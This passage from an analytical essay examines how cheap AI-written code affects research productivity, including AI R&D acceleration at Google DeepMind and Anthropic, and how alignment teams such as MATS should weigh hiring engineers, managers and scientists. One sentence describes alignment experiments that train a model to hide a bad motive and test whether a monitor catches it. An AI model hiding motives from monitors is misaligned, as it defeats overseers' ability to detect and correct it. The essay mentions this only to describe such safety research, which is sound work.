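In the example, this is 1/(0.7 + 0.03) ≈ 1.37. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law. Doubling the speed of coding gives a speed-up of 1.18, and making it ten times faster gives 1.37. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would run only 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast, so there is little to gain from speeding up coding further.

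The overall speed-up depends on how much of the work is coding. Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development, so making coding ten times faster would speed up development by a factor of 1.29 to 1.46. A biology laboratory that spends 5% of its time on code would speed up by only about 5%.

The formula also assumes that the other 70 days stay the same. If the team needs ten more days to check what the AI wrote, the project takes 83 days and the speed-up falls to 1.20. If checking adds 27 days, there is no gain.

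### Redesigning projects around cheap code

People can get past the limit by changing how they do the project. Suppose that 35 of the 70 other days are spent checking data by hand. The team could write software to do this, but at the old speed that would take another 60 days of coding. The project would then take 125 days instead of 100, so nobody would have chosen to do it that way. Once coding is ten times faster, the 90 days of coding take 9 and the whole project takes 44, which is 2.3 times as fast as the original. The remaining 35 days of other work still limit the speedup, but the limit has risen from 1.43 to about 2.9.

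Economists measure how easily people can make such swaps by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people use about σ% more of it for each hour of other work. When a team always picks the fastest mix, the formula becomes

speed-up = ((1 − f) + f·k^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is zero, no redesign is possible and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes k^f, the same multiplicative formula used earlier for support staff. The table shows the speed-up for a project that is initially 30% coding.

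| σ | Coding ten times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.00 | no limit |

How much cheap coding can do for research therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to guess from first principles.

### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated it for software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and used records from GitHub and Microsoft to see when each adopted an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with developers from the same year who had no recorded AI use would have been less reliable, because some of those developers were probably using AI privately.

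The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a version ready for people to use.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
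| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180%, while releases increased by 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen overall but total use of new apps had not. Either the additional apps were poor, or users hadn't found them yet.

The pattern across the stages fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between code and the human work that follows it, which makes them strong complements. Demirer and colleagues prove that with any elasticity below 1, even an unlimited supply of code raises final output by only a limited amount unless AI also fully automates the later stages.

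That proof assumes that people's effort at the later stages stays fixed, which greatly reduces the gain. Suppose 1% more code raises the next stage's output by 0.3%. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no change in effort, unlimited code would raise output by only 13%. If developers moved all their coding time to the later stages, the gain would be 61%, as in the earlier table. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their effort in practice.

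Releases are also an imperfect measure of output. The study mostly covers public projects and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Most research code resembles this in-house software, and a laboratory's script can be valuable after one run even if no one releases it.

### A company that ordered its output to double

The second study follows a mid-sized software firm long enough to see whether practice increases the gain. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

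The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This reduces the selection problem, which arises because the early adopters were already far more productive than other developers.

The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling could be due to anything that changed across the whole company. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

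Keeping up with reviews became harder. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later undid and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. Perhaps the old reviews had been more thorough than necessary, or the problems will take longer to appear.

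He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it let developers use as much AI as they liked. They can't determine the exact effect, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Pull requests are the fourth of the six stages in Demirer and colleagues' table, so doubling them could lead to a much smaller increase in what reaches customers.

### Has Google DeepMind's research sped up?

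AI laboratories should be the best place to look for an effect on research, because so much of their work is code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on one of Google DeepMind's models, has a section headed "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The next heading adds that some components are being automated, but humans remain involved.

Human involvement need not limit the pace much if each task takes people less time. If every code change used to take an hour of a person's time and now takes 15 minutes, people can make four times as many changes while still being involved in all of them.

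Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). According to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026), Google had released four Gemini 4 models in just over five weeks, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process ran without people.

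The two statements are compatible, because AI can contribute a great deal to progress without speeding it up if progress would otherwise have slowed as the easy improvements ran out. The laboratory may also have sped up since October. The four releases are poor evidence of that, because they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can choose how many variants to release. The October finding is more informative because it covers the whole process of AI research, not the number of products.

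### A faster pace at Anthropic

An outside assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached a different conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published it as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

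METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. An index of scores on many tests has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

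METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic's pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI raised it from there to 2, a factor of about 1.67. A project that spends 30% of its time on coding could speed up by a factor of at most 1.43, even if coding took no time. If METR is right, coding must take up more than 30% of AI research, or AI must be speeding up other tasks, or Anthropic has redesigned its work. If the true pace is nearer 1.3 times the old level, faster coding alone could explain it.

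Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public version of Anthropic's August report was also more cautious than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

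Even so, METR had wide access and took no payment, and its finding went against some informed expectations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding is the best evidence so far that cheap support work can accompany much faster research, although it is based on how well models do on tests, and original ideas may not have increased as much.

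### What researchers say about their own work

AI companies also ask their staff how much AI helps, but the answers are less reliable. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. Among other problems, the sample was small, the framing was poor, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Dubach describes a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since that 2025 trial, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

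OpenAI's evidence comes partly from records of its researchers' work. The researchers are contributing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents more complex tasks. But OpenAI says overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these activities have, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Evidence from scientists in other fields is similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google and Google DeepMind, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of this time on more research. Adding all seven hours to a 20-hour research week would raise output by about 20%, using the earlier exponent of 0.6. This is probably too high, since the scientists spent some of the time on other things and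 may have overestimated the saving.

The same scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. The backlog counts against the view that good ideas are scarce, unless most of the untested hypotheses are weak. Generating one now takes a few seconds, so the backlog may mean only that scientists need more judgement to choose between hypotheses.

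### Computing power, review and judgement

One explanation for the modest gains is that something other than support work limits output. In AI research, that could easily be computing power. Suppose a team has enough chips to run 20 experiments a week, and its engineers used to prepare 20. With AI they can prepare 100, but 80 of those have to wait. The team can still gain by picking the best 20, stopping failed runs early or writing more efficient code so that the same chips run 30. But none of these is likely to give it five times the results.

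Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing resources that Google uses to develop its next models. If the agents allocate chips better than people did, they could ease the shortage of computing time as well as add to the demand for it.

There is little direct evidence on computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. This doesn't rule out a chip shortage, and Anthropic might have sped up even more with more chips.

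The evidence that review limits output is clearer. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's technology office, spent days on an enormous pull request with AI and found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. He and colleagues found the same shift across a whole company. This shift would explain why the gains Demirer and colleagues report shrink at each stage.

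Review may be a worse bottleneck in research than in business software. Customers complain about a faulty feature and somebody fixes it, but a faulty analysis can produce a plausible result that nobody has a reason to question. The flat rate of undone changes at He and colleagues' company is therefore weak evidence that a laboratory can safely review its code less carefully.

### Or are the gains just late?

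The other explanation is that organisations take time to learn how to use cheap support. He and his colleagues point out that large investments in information technology between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work and taught people new skills. Their own results fit this explanation, since developers gained 12% at first and much more with continued use. The gains were also concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in the oldest projects. A laboratory with fifteen years of tangled analysis scripts may have to tidy them up before AI can help much with them.

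If the gains are only delayed, they should keep growing as people gain experience, and releases should start to catch up with code. If something else is the bottleneck, the gains should level off however skilled people become. Releases have risen with each generation of tools, by about 10% with autocomplete and a further 20% with agents that work alongside the developer. But the newer tools also do more of the later work, so the increase isn't clear evidence that people are learning.

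Anthropic's acceleration is the strongest evidence for the second explanation. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take the finding largely on trust.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Review and computing power limit what most organisations can gain from easily produced code, but a team can ease these limits by learning to test code automatically, which reduces the need for human review, and by buying more chips over a few years. Judgement about what to study may be the slowest limit to change, although AI is starting to help with that too.

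### Hiring research engineers now

If coding isn't the bottleneck, a laboratory should be wary of hiring an engineer mainly to turn other people's plans into code. If four engineers each spend 30% of their time coding and coding becomes ten times faster, their work takes 73% as long, so three engineers can do roughly what four did before (4 × 0.73 = 2.9). The laboratory would do better to spend the fourth salary on computing power if a shortage of chips is delaying experiments, or on someone who can check results if there is a backlog of code to review.

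Somebody still has to check the work AI does, and this shouldn't fall to the lead scientist by default. A scientist who has 20 research hours a week and spends four of them reviewing code has 16 left for everything else. If the amount of code to review doubles, that drops to 12, a quarter less. A research engineer who takes over the reviewing can give the scientist back all eight hours.

If the gains from AI come late, laboratories have more reason to hire engineers soon. Engineers have to rebuild old code, write automatic tests and redesign experiments before AI can do more of the work, and a laboratory that puts this off will get the benefits later. Cutting engineering posts because AI can write code would remove the people best able to make these changes. If each project takes less engineering, more projects may become worth attempting, so the laboratory could end up wanting more engineers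 than before.

The most valuable engineers are those who can tell whether an experiment's code is right and decide what to automate next. He and colleagues cite evidence that it is mostly experienced developers who can evaluate and debug AI's work, which favours senior hires for now. But the next experienced engineers will come from today's juniors, who may not learn to spot subtle errors if AI has always written their code.

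It is harder to say how long this advice will hold. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within the term of a five-year grant. A laboratory hiring an engineer today should therefore expect the job to change, and choose someone who could also design experiments or help interpret the results.

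## Staffing an alignment research team

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of their work consists of computer experiments, such as training a model to hide a bad motive and then testing whether a monitor catches it.

Support staff on an alignment research team are mostly research engineers, research managers and operations staff. People in the field disagree about which of these a team should hire next, and whether it should instead hire someone who can lead research.

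### Who does what

MATS, a fellowship that trains newcomers to AI safety research, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that the leading AI companies treat safety research and implementation as separate jobs. A researcher might find a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests more often, and an engineer then has to build it into the company's product without making the model worse at coding, getting facts right or following instructions. The engineering work takes years of software experience, so companies mostly fill those jobs with engineers they already employ.

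Institutes outside the companies are smaller, and people's jobs overlap more. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied AI alongside other risks to humanity, had about 40 staff at its peak. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that most of the institute's really successful operations staff also joined research discussions and helped write papers. One administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of a sister centre at Cambridge.

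Training programmes employ the most support staff relative to scientists. The biographies on MATS's staff page in November 2026 cover about 71 people.

| Role at MATS | Staff |
|---|---|
| Research managers | 28 |
| Operations and office staff | 11 |
| Community staff, who organise events and look after wellbeing | 5 |
| Computing staff | 3 |
| Everyone else, including leadership, admissions, finance and security | 24 |

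The lead scientists are mentors, most of whom work for other organisations. MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Each research manager has about four of those fellows, but the workload is heavier than that ratio suggests because some fellows stay for another six months or more, overlapping with the next group.

In *About my Job*, a research manager who worked at MATS in London in 2025 describes meeting each fellow for half an hour every week, then doing about an hour of other work for that fellow. In the meeting they go over progress, question the plan for the next experiments and decide what to ask the mentor. Afterwards the manager might comment on a draft, help with a grant application or sort out access to computers. This work had come to take less than half of the manager's week, because the job also included managing other research managers, planning events and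 finding a new office.

A rough count of people working full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025 doesn't show how many support staff there are per scientist. It found about 1,100 people, some 600 of them in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. "Non-technical" here means policy, governance and advocacy, so it includes policy researchers but not the office manager of a technical institute, who counts as technical.

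### What these organisations say they lack

The kind of staff that alignment teams most want has changed as AI has improved. In 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues reported from an earlier round of MATS interviews that safety teams at AI companies most wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an established line of research, followed by people who organise and facilitate research. The teams had a long list of experiments waiting, so they naturally complained of having too few people to run them.

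By late 2025, MATS's interviewees said the main constraint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work falls, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore looked for people who needed little supervision, and turned away promising candidates who needed more. The interviewees still wanted people to run experiments, but most of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

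Others think the shortage is in support roles. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has said that the field is bottlenecked on research managers, according to *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026). 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that people neglect operations and management roles because working directly on the problem seems more exciting. It also expects teams to need more experienced managers as they delegate work to AI.

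All of this is opinion. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews. Because MATS employs research managers itself, Kidd sees their value firsthand but also has a reason to stress it. Hiring managers probably notice the roles they struggle to fill more than the roles they never thought of creating.

Application numbers provide some independent evidence that junior researchers aren't scarce. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and it made about 120 offers. The evidence on mentors is less clear. MATS had about three fellows per mentor in winter 2023–24 (63 fellows and about 20 mentors) and 1.2 in summer 2026. Mentors may have become easier to find, or each may have less time to give.

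The two camps may partly be describing the same shortage. Judging whether an experiment is worth running takes a good researcher, but supervision also includes tasks that don't, such as noticing that someone has been stuck for days. In the winter programme, the median fellow said their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. At that rate, a mentor with eight hours a week can supervise four fellows. If a research manager handles half an hour of each fellow's two hours, the mentor can supervise five.

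How much research managers can help depends on who can do the job. If a good one has to be nearly as strong a scientist as the mentor, hiring one takes a potential lead scientist away from research and doesn't ease the shortage of lead scientists. In the winter survey, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience. The London research manager, who had spent ten years managing software products for financial firms, thought that deep technical understanding was often unnecessary. MATS's job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026) asks for two to five years' experience, which can be in managing projects or people.

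### What research managers add, by fellows' and mentors' own estimates

MATS first offered fellows optional help with planning or productivity. In autumn 2023 it tried a more structured approach with the researcher Ethan Perez, who was mentoring several fellows. A staff member met each fellow weekly, asked about the research itself and sent Perez a summary of their progress and problems. This worked well enough to become MATS's main form of support that winter.

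At the end of the winter programme, MATS asked fellows and mentors to estimate how much more they had accomplished because of research management, how many productive hours it had added over ten weeks, and how large a grant would have been equally valuable to them.

| Self-reported gain | Fellows: average | Fellows: median | Mentors: average | Mentors: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accomplished | 14% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
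| Extra productive hours in ten weeks | 21 | 10 | 8.9 | 4 |
| Equivalent grant | $1,711 | $1,000 | $5,900 | $3,000 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so 21 extra hours is a gain of about 5%, not 14%. Research management may also have improved how fellows used their other hours, for example by stopping a bad experiment early. Consistent with this, some people reported no extra hours but still put a value on the help. It is just as likely that people find such questions hard to answer and give round numbers.

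The dollar values add up to about $184,000 for fellows and mentors together. MATS advertised a Berkeley salary range of $130,000 to $180,000 for research managers in 2026, and ten weeks' pay at the middle of that range is about $30,000. The total would therefore pay for six managers. At 15 to 20 fellows per manager, 63 fellows need three or four. This suggests good value, although a few large answers raise the averages. If everyone had given the median answer, the total would be about $101,000, roughly the cost of three or four managers.

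The new model also made little difference to what fellows reported. MATS found that the earlier, optional service in summer 2023 gained fellows an average of 22 hours, almost the same as in the winter, though those who used it had spent an average of just 3.4 hours in meetings. The average value fell from $3,705 to $1,711, while the median rose from $750 to $1,000. Most of the benefit to fellows may come from having anyone outside the project to talk to each week. The new model did more for mentors, whom the earlier staff didn't usually meet.

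Without research managers, mentors would have done some of this work themselves. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of the same value, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. For 95% of mentors, taking on one more fellow would have meant less progress on their own projects. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in with better support.

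Research management also seems to help most when researchers have less supervision. Some MATS fellows continue for several months after the main programme and see their mentors less often. In 2024 MATS found that research management was more helpful in this phase, though some highly independent fellows needed very little of it. That exception counts somewhat against the idea that research managers multiply talent, since we would then expect the strongest researchers to gain the most. Independence isn't the same as talent, but the two probably go together in junior researchers.

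Former fellows give research managers a smaller share of the credit. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 13 said one-to-one support from staff had helped them, while 32 mentioned research skill, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. Engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The question was also about careers, and a reference from a famous mentor helps a career more than a weekly meeting that kept a project on course.

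### The Future of Humanity Institute

Poor administration can stop a research institute from using money and people it already has. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. According to Sandberg, who worked there, the university's philosophy faculty controlled hiring and grants, and its rules and slow decisions led to a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy".

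One administrator worked out that getting a small grant paid into the institute's account took 308 emails, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work. In 2018 the institute won £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest donation in the faculty's history up to then. Much of it remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process hires and later stopped hiring.

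The faculty froze fundraising and hiring in 2020. Lead researchers and most of the junior ones left. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, became a separate organisation in 2021 to escape the restrictions. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

More operations staff could have answered more emails but not lifted the freeze. The institute lacked the authority to act, a constraint that also applied to purchasing at the National Institutes of Health. Its administrators were by all accounts exceptional. Bostrom recalls one who worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks and another with a law degree from Yale who began by volunteering for the lowest-level office tasks. An institute in this position might gain more from leaving its host than from hiring another administrator.

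Sandberg says that his report is his own perspective and won't be unbiased, and it doesn't include the faculty's side. He also blames the institute for investing too little in its relationship with the faculty, misjudging how the rest of the university would receive its messages, and keeping an informal structure after it had outgrown it. Better operations staff might have helped with all three problems, partly by explaining an unusual institute to the rest of the university.

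The loss to research is hard to estimate because the pandemic began in the same year as the freeze and many of those who left carried on their work elsewhere. The institute had also done well with very few staff in its first years, when it had three salaried researchers besides the director and produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Philosophers can write papers with little help, but the institute needed more administration when it began to use large grants to hire dozens of people on short contracts.

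### A rule for the next hire

The earlier comparison of scribes with doctors can be turned into a rule for a team with money for one more salary. Let each scientist produce one unit of research a year, and suppose that another scientist would add one more. A support hire costs c times as much as a scientist and raises the output of each of n scientists by a share g, for a total gain of n·g. Spending the same money on scientists would add c units. The support hire is therefore better value if

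g > c/n

If c is 0.7, the support hire has to raise each scientist's output by more than 17.5% on a team of four scientists, or by more than 7% on a team of ten.

Sharing a support hire more widely doesn't always raise the total gain, because the number of people supported (n) can affect the gain for each (g). At an hour and a half per fellow, a research manager who did nothing else could look after 26 fellows in a 40-hour week. If other duties took up half the week, the number would fall to 13. If doubling n halves the time for each person, and that halves the gain, the total stays the same. A testing tool that a research engineer builds doesn't have this limit. Wide sharing is therefore a strong argument for hiring someone to build tools and a weaker one for hiring someone who helps by spending time with each person.

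We can apply the rule to MATS by comparing the value of a manager with that of another fellow. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes a manager with five research groups of three or four fellows each, so n is 15 to 20. The midpoint of the advertised salary range is $155,000 a year, and fellows in winter 2023–24 received $4,800 a month, or $57,600 a year. The ratio of salary to stipend, c, is therefore about 2.7, and the threshold, c/n, is 13% to 18%. The fellows' average estimate of 14% is just above the bottom of that range, while the median of 10% is below it.

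But a fellow costs more than the stipend, because MATS also pays for offices, housing and computing. If these double the cost, the threshold falls to between 7% and 9%. Both estimates exceed that, but the 5% implied by fellows' extra hours is still below it. The gains to the five mentors could make up the difference, since their time is worth much more. Mentors who reported extra hours valued them at an average of $690 an hour, while a research manager on $155,000 costs about $75 an hour. At those rates, a manager could spend nine hours saving a mentor one hour and still break even.

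Research managers also need someone to manage them. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* says that a senior research manager starts with a team of three or four. If a senior research manager earning $200,000 spends half the week leading four research managers, that adds $25,000 to the cost of each and raises c by about 16%.

### Diminishing returns and scarce supervisors

If adding scientists has diminishing returns, a support hire has less to beat. In the multiplicative formula, spending c on scientists' time raises output by a factor of (1 + c/n)^a, so the rule becomes

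g > (1 + c/n)^a − 1

The table uses c = 0.7 and the earlier exponent of 0.6 for scientists' time.

| Scientists served | Threshold, simple rule | Threshold with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 37% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 7% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 2.1% |

Support has diminishing returns too. With an exponent of 0.2, a second support hire raises the team's output by 15%, a third by 8%, a fourth by 6%, a fifth by 4.6% and a sixth by 3.7%. A team of four scientists should therefore stop at two support staff, and a team of ten at five. Nobody has measured these exponents for alignment teams, so reconsidering after each hire whether to add more support is more useful than relying on these numbers.

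The type of scientist matters as much as the number. If another scientist adds u units instead of one, the simple threshold becomes c·u/n. A junior researcher who produces one unit but takes up half a unit of a senior colleague's time has a u of 0.5. For a team of four, this halves the original threshold to about 9%. A lead scientist who can also put idle juniors to good use might have a u of 2, which doubles the original threshold to 35%.

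A team that is short of supervisors has a reason to hire support staff instead of more juniors, and a reason to prefer a good lead scientist to either, if it can find one. MATS's interviewees say good lead scientists are very hard to find. A team that has searched for a year without success should compare the support hire with the researcher it could get.

### Work that AI can take over

If AI can do a share r of the support hire's work at almost no cost, the team will get that part of the benefit anyway. The hire is worth only the rest, and the rule becomes

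g > c / (n·(1 − r))

where g is the gain from the whole job. If AI can do half of it, the threshold doubles, to 35% for four scientists and 14% for ten.

In two situations, this overstates the case against hiring. A support hire who needs half the time for each scientist may be able to serve twice as many, which brings the threshold back down. AI may also take over part of the scientist's job. If it does half of each job, the two effects cancel out, so the comparison depends on which job AI takes over faster.

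MATS's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for judgement, people skills and the ability to direct AI systems to grow. They also found that senior engineers got much more out of AI than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. If they are right, r is high for a junior engineer who implements other people's experiments and lower for a research manager or a senior engineer. The forecast applies better to writing code than to whole projects, since Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up even with AI writing most of its code.

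### What carries over from biology

The British estimate that one lead scientist adds about as many papers as five other group members is probably the finding that carries over best to alignment research. Alignment organisations describe the same situation when they say they have money and applicants but nobody to supervise the applicants.

The evidence on originality should apply to alignment teams too. In basic research, the Japanese laboratories whose members shared planning and bench work did better, perhaps because such projects change direction as results come in. Much alignment research also changes direction this way, so a team that separates planners from coders may miss important unexpected results. Implementation work at an AI company is closer to that of the applied laboratories, where a clear division of labor did less harm.

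The weak results for technicians are a poor guide to the effect of research engineers, whose work is more like developing the microscopes and data systems that spread to many laboratories. That kind of work has its own weakness, because many tools find few users.

Losing research materials should also do less lasting damage to an alignment team than to a laboratory. Laboratory heads who lost specimens and home-made instruments to fires and floods still published less twenty years later, but an alignment team can keep copies of its code and data in several places. Those copies don't preserve what an engineer remembers about why the code works as it does. Good notes and tests preserve some of this knowledge, and AI can help a successor work out the rest from the code.

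The other big difference is how long results take. A biologist may wait months for mice and years for a paper, while many computer experiments finish within days. MATS surveyed the 36 fellows who stayed on after its winter programme about five months after the extension. Only 18 answered, and MATS reports that about 75% of them had published something, including blog posts and code. An alignment team can therefore learn within a few months whether a support hire is helping, while biologists may have to wait three years.

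Paper counts are a worse measure of output in alignment research than in biology, because an AI company's safety team may do its most useful work by changing a product and never write it up. Spending on chips also reduces the money available for salaries, far more than spending on pipettes does in a biology lab.

### Finding out what holds a team back

The most useful sign is where work waits.

| What the team sees | What is probably short |
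|---|---|
| It has agreed on experiments that nobody has time to build | Research engineers |
| The code is ready, but jobs wait days to run | Computing power |
| Results pile up before anyone checks or interprets them | Senior researchers' time |
| Projects drift for weeks before the lead scientist finds out | Research managers |
| Grants sit unspent and job offers take months | Operations staff, or the authority to act |
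| New staff get projects that nobody would have chosen last year | People with good research questions |

A team can find out what is delaying its projects by recording each week what each one is waiting for. Suppose that eight projects lose 40 working days in a month, 25 of them waiting for code to be written, ten waiting for chips and five waiting for approvals. An engineer is the obvious hire, but could recover at most 25 of those days, and fewer if the finished code lengthens the queue for chips.

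A waiting list can overstate a team's need for support staff, because people request more work when they don't have to give up anything to get it. A list of fifty experiments may contain only five good ones. The lead scientist can check by ranking the experiments and asking whether the result of the tenth would change anyone's mind. If it wouldn't, the team has enough support staff for now and needs better research questions.

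Complaints can also mislead. Researchers who have never had a research manager may not know what one would do for them, and lead scientists have trouble noticing when they are the bottleneck themselves. Measuring how long drafts and results wait in each person's inbox is more reliable than asking.

The best way to check whether a research manager helps is a short trial. Some fellowships already hire research managers for about three months, which would cost about $39,000 at the middle of MATS's salary range. The team should decide beforehand what it expects to change, such as the number of experiments finished or the hours the lead scientist spends on research, and compare two similar groups if it has them. A trial works less well for hiring a lead scientist. MATS's interviewees said three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close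 supervision.

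## What a non-research role is worth

A team can decide whether to create a support post by comparing its cost with the gain to each scientist. The worth of the person in the post is harder to estimate because their output appears in other people's papers. One starting point is how much scientists would pay for help.

### What scientists would give up for help

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey of 4,003 professors at about 150 American universities. The professors imagined four offers from their university, each lasting five years: $250,000 more in guaranteed research funding, $1 million more, no administrative duties, or 20 extra hours of duties a month. For each offer, they gave the lowest salary at which they would accept it. For example, a professor earning $140,000 who would accept a salary as low as $125,000 to avoid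 250 hours of administration a year is willing to give up $15,000, or $60 for each hour avoided.

The median professor would give up $68 of salary for one hour less of administration, and 10 cents of salary for an extra dollar of research funding. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid about $30 an hour for a scribe. If an assistant at that wage takes an hour to save the professor an hour, the professor alone would value the help at more than twice its cost.

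Professors value research money oddly little by comparison. The median professor would give up only $3 of salary for $30 of research funding, which would pay for that hour of an assistant's time. If professors could use research money to relieve themselves of administration, they should value it much more. Presumably they often can't, because grant rules forbid it or the duties include committee meetings that an assistant can't attend for them.

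The $68 also reflects more than the value of research time, since many professors would pay to avoid an hour of administration even if they did no research in that hour. Bertolotti and colleagues modeled how professors divide their time, then used the model to find the division of duties and funding that would produce the most research. Moving duties between professors raised total output by only about 1%, while moving funding raised it by about 150%. An assistant removes duties instead of passing them to a colleague, so the 1% isn't an estimate of what assistants add. But it does suggest that the $68 is a better guide to how much scientists value help than to how much that help adds to research.

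The pay cuts in the survey were hypothetical, and people may offer more when they don't have to pay. Bertolotti and colleagues checked for this by also asking what respondents would pay for fast internet at home. If some people named high prices for everything, their prices for internet and research help would tend to be high together, but the two were only weakly related. Professors with higher hourly pay also put a higher price on their time, as we would expect. Only 3.3% of the people invited completed the survey, though tests using randomly assigned incentives and reminders showed little sign that this distorted the prices.

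### The same assistant beside different scientists

The prices also give a clue to how productive professors think they are. A professor who would give up $20,000 for a larger research budget probably expects to do more with it than one who would give up $2,000. The first might just care more about research, or hate writing grant proposals, so Bertolotti and colleagues adjusted for salary, working hours, existing funding and other differences. They assumed that

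Y = α·B^γ·R^(1−γ)

where Y is research output, B is funding, R is research time, γ is the weight of funding relative to time, and α is the professor's productivity. Someone with twice the α gets twice as much research from the same money and hours.

Within broad fields, a professor at the 90th percentile of α was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Adjusting for narrower field and other characteristics reduced the ratio to about 29.

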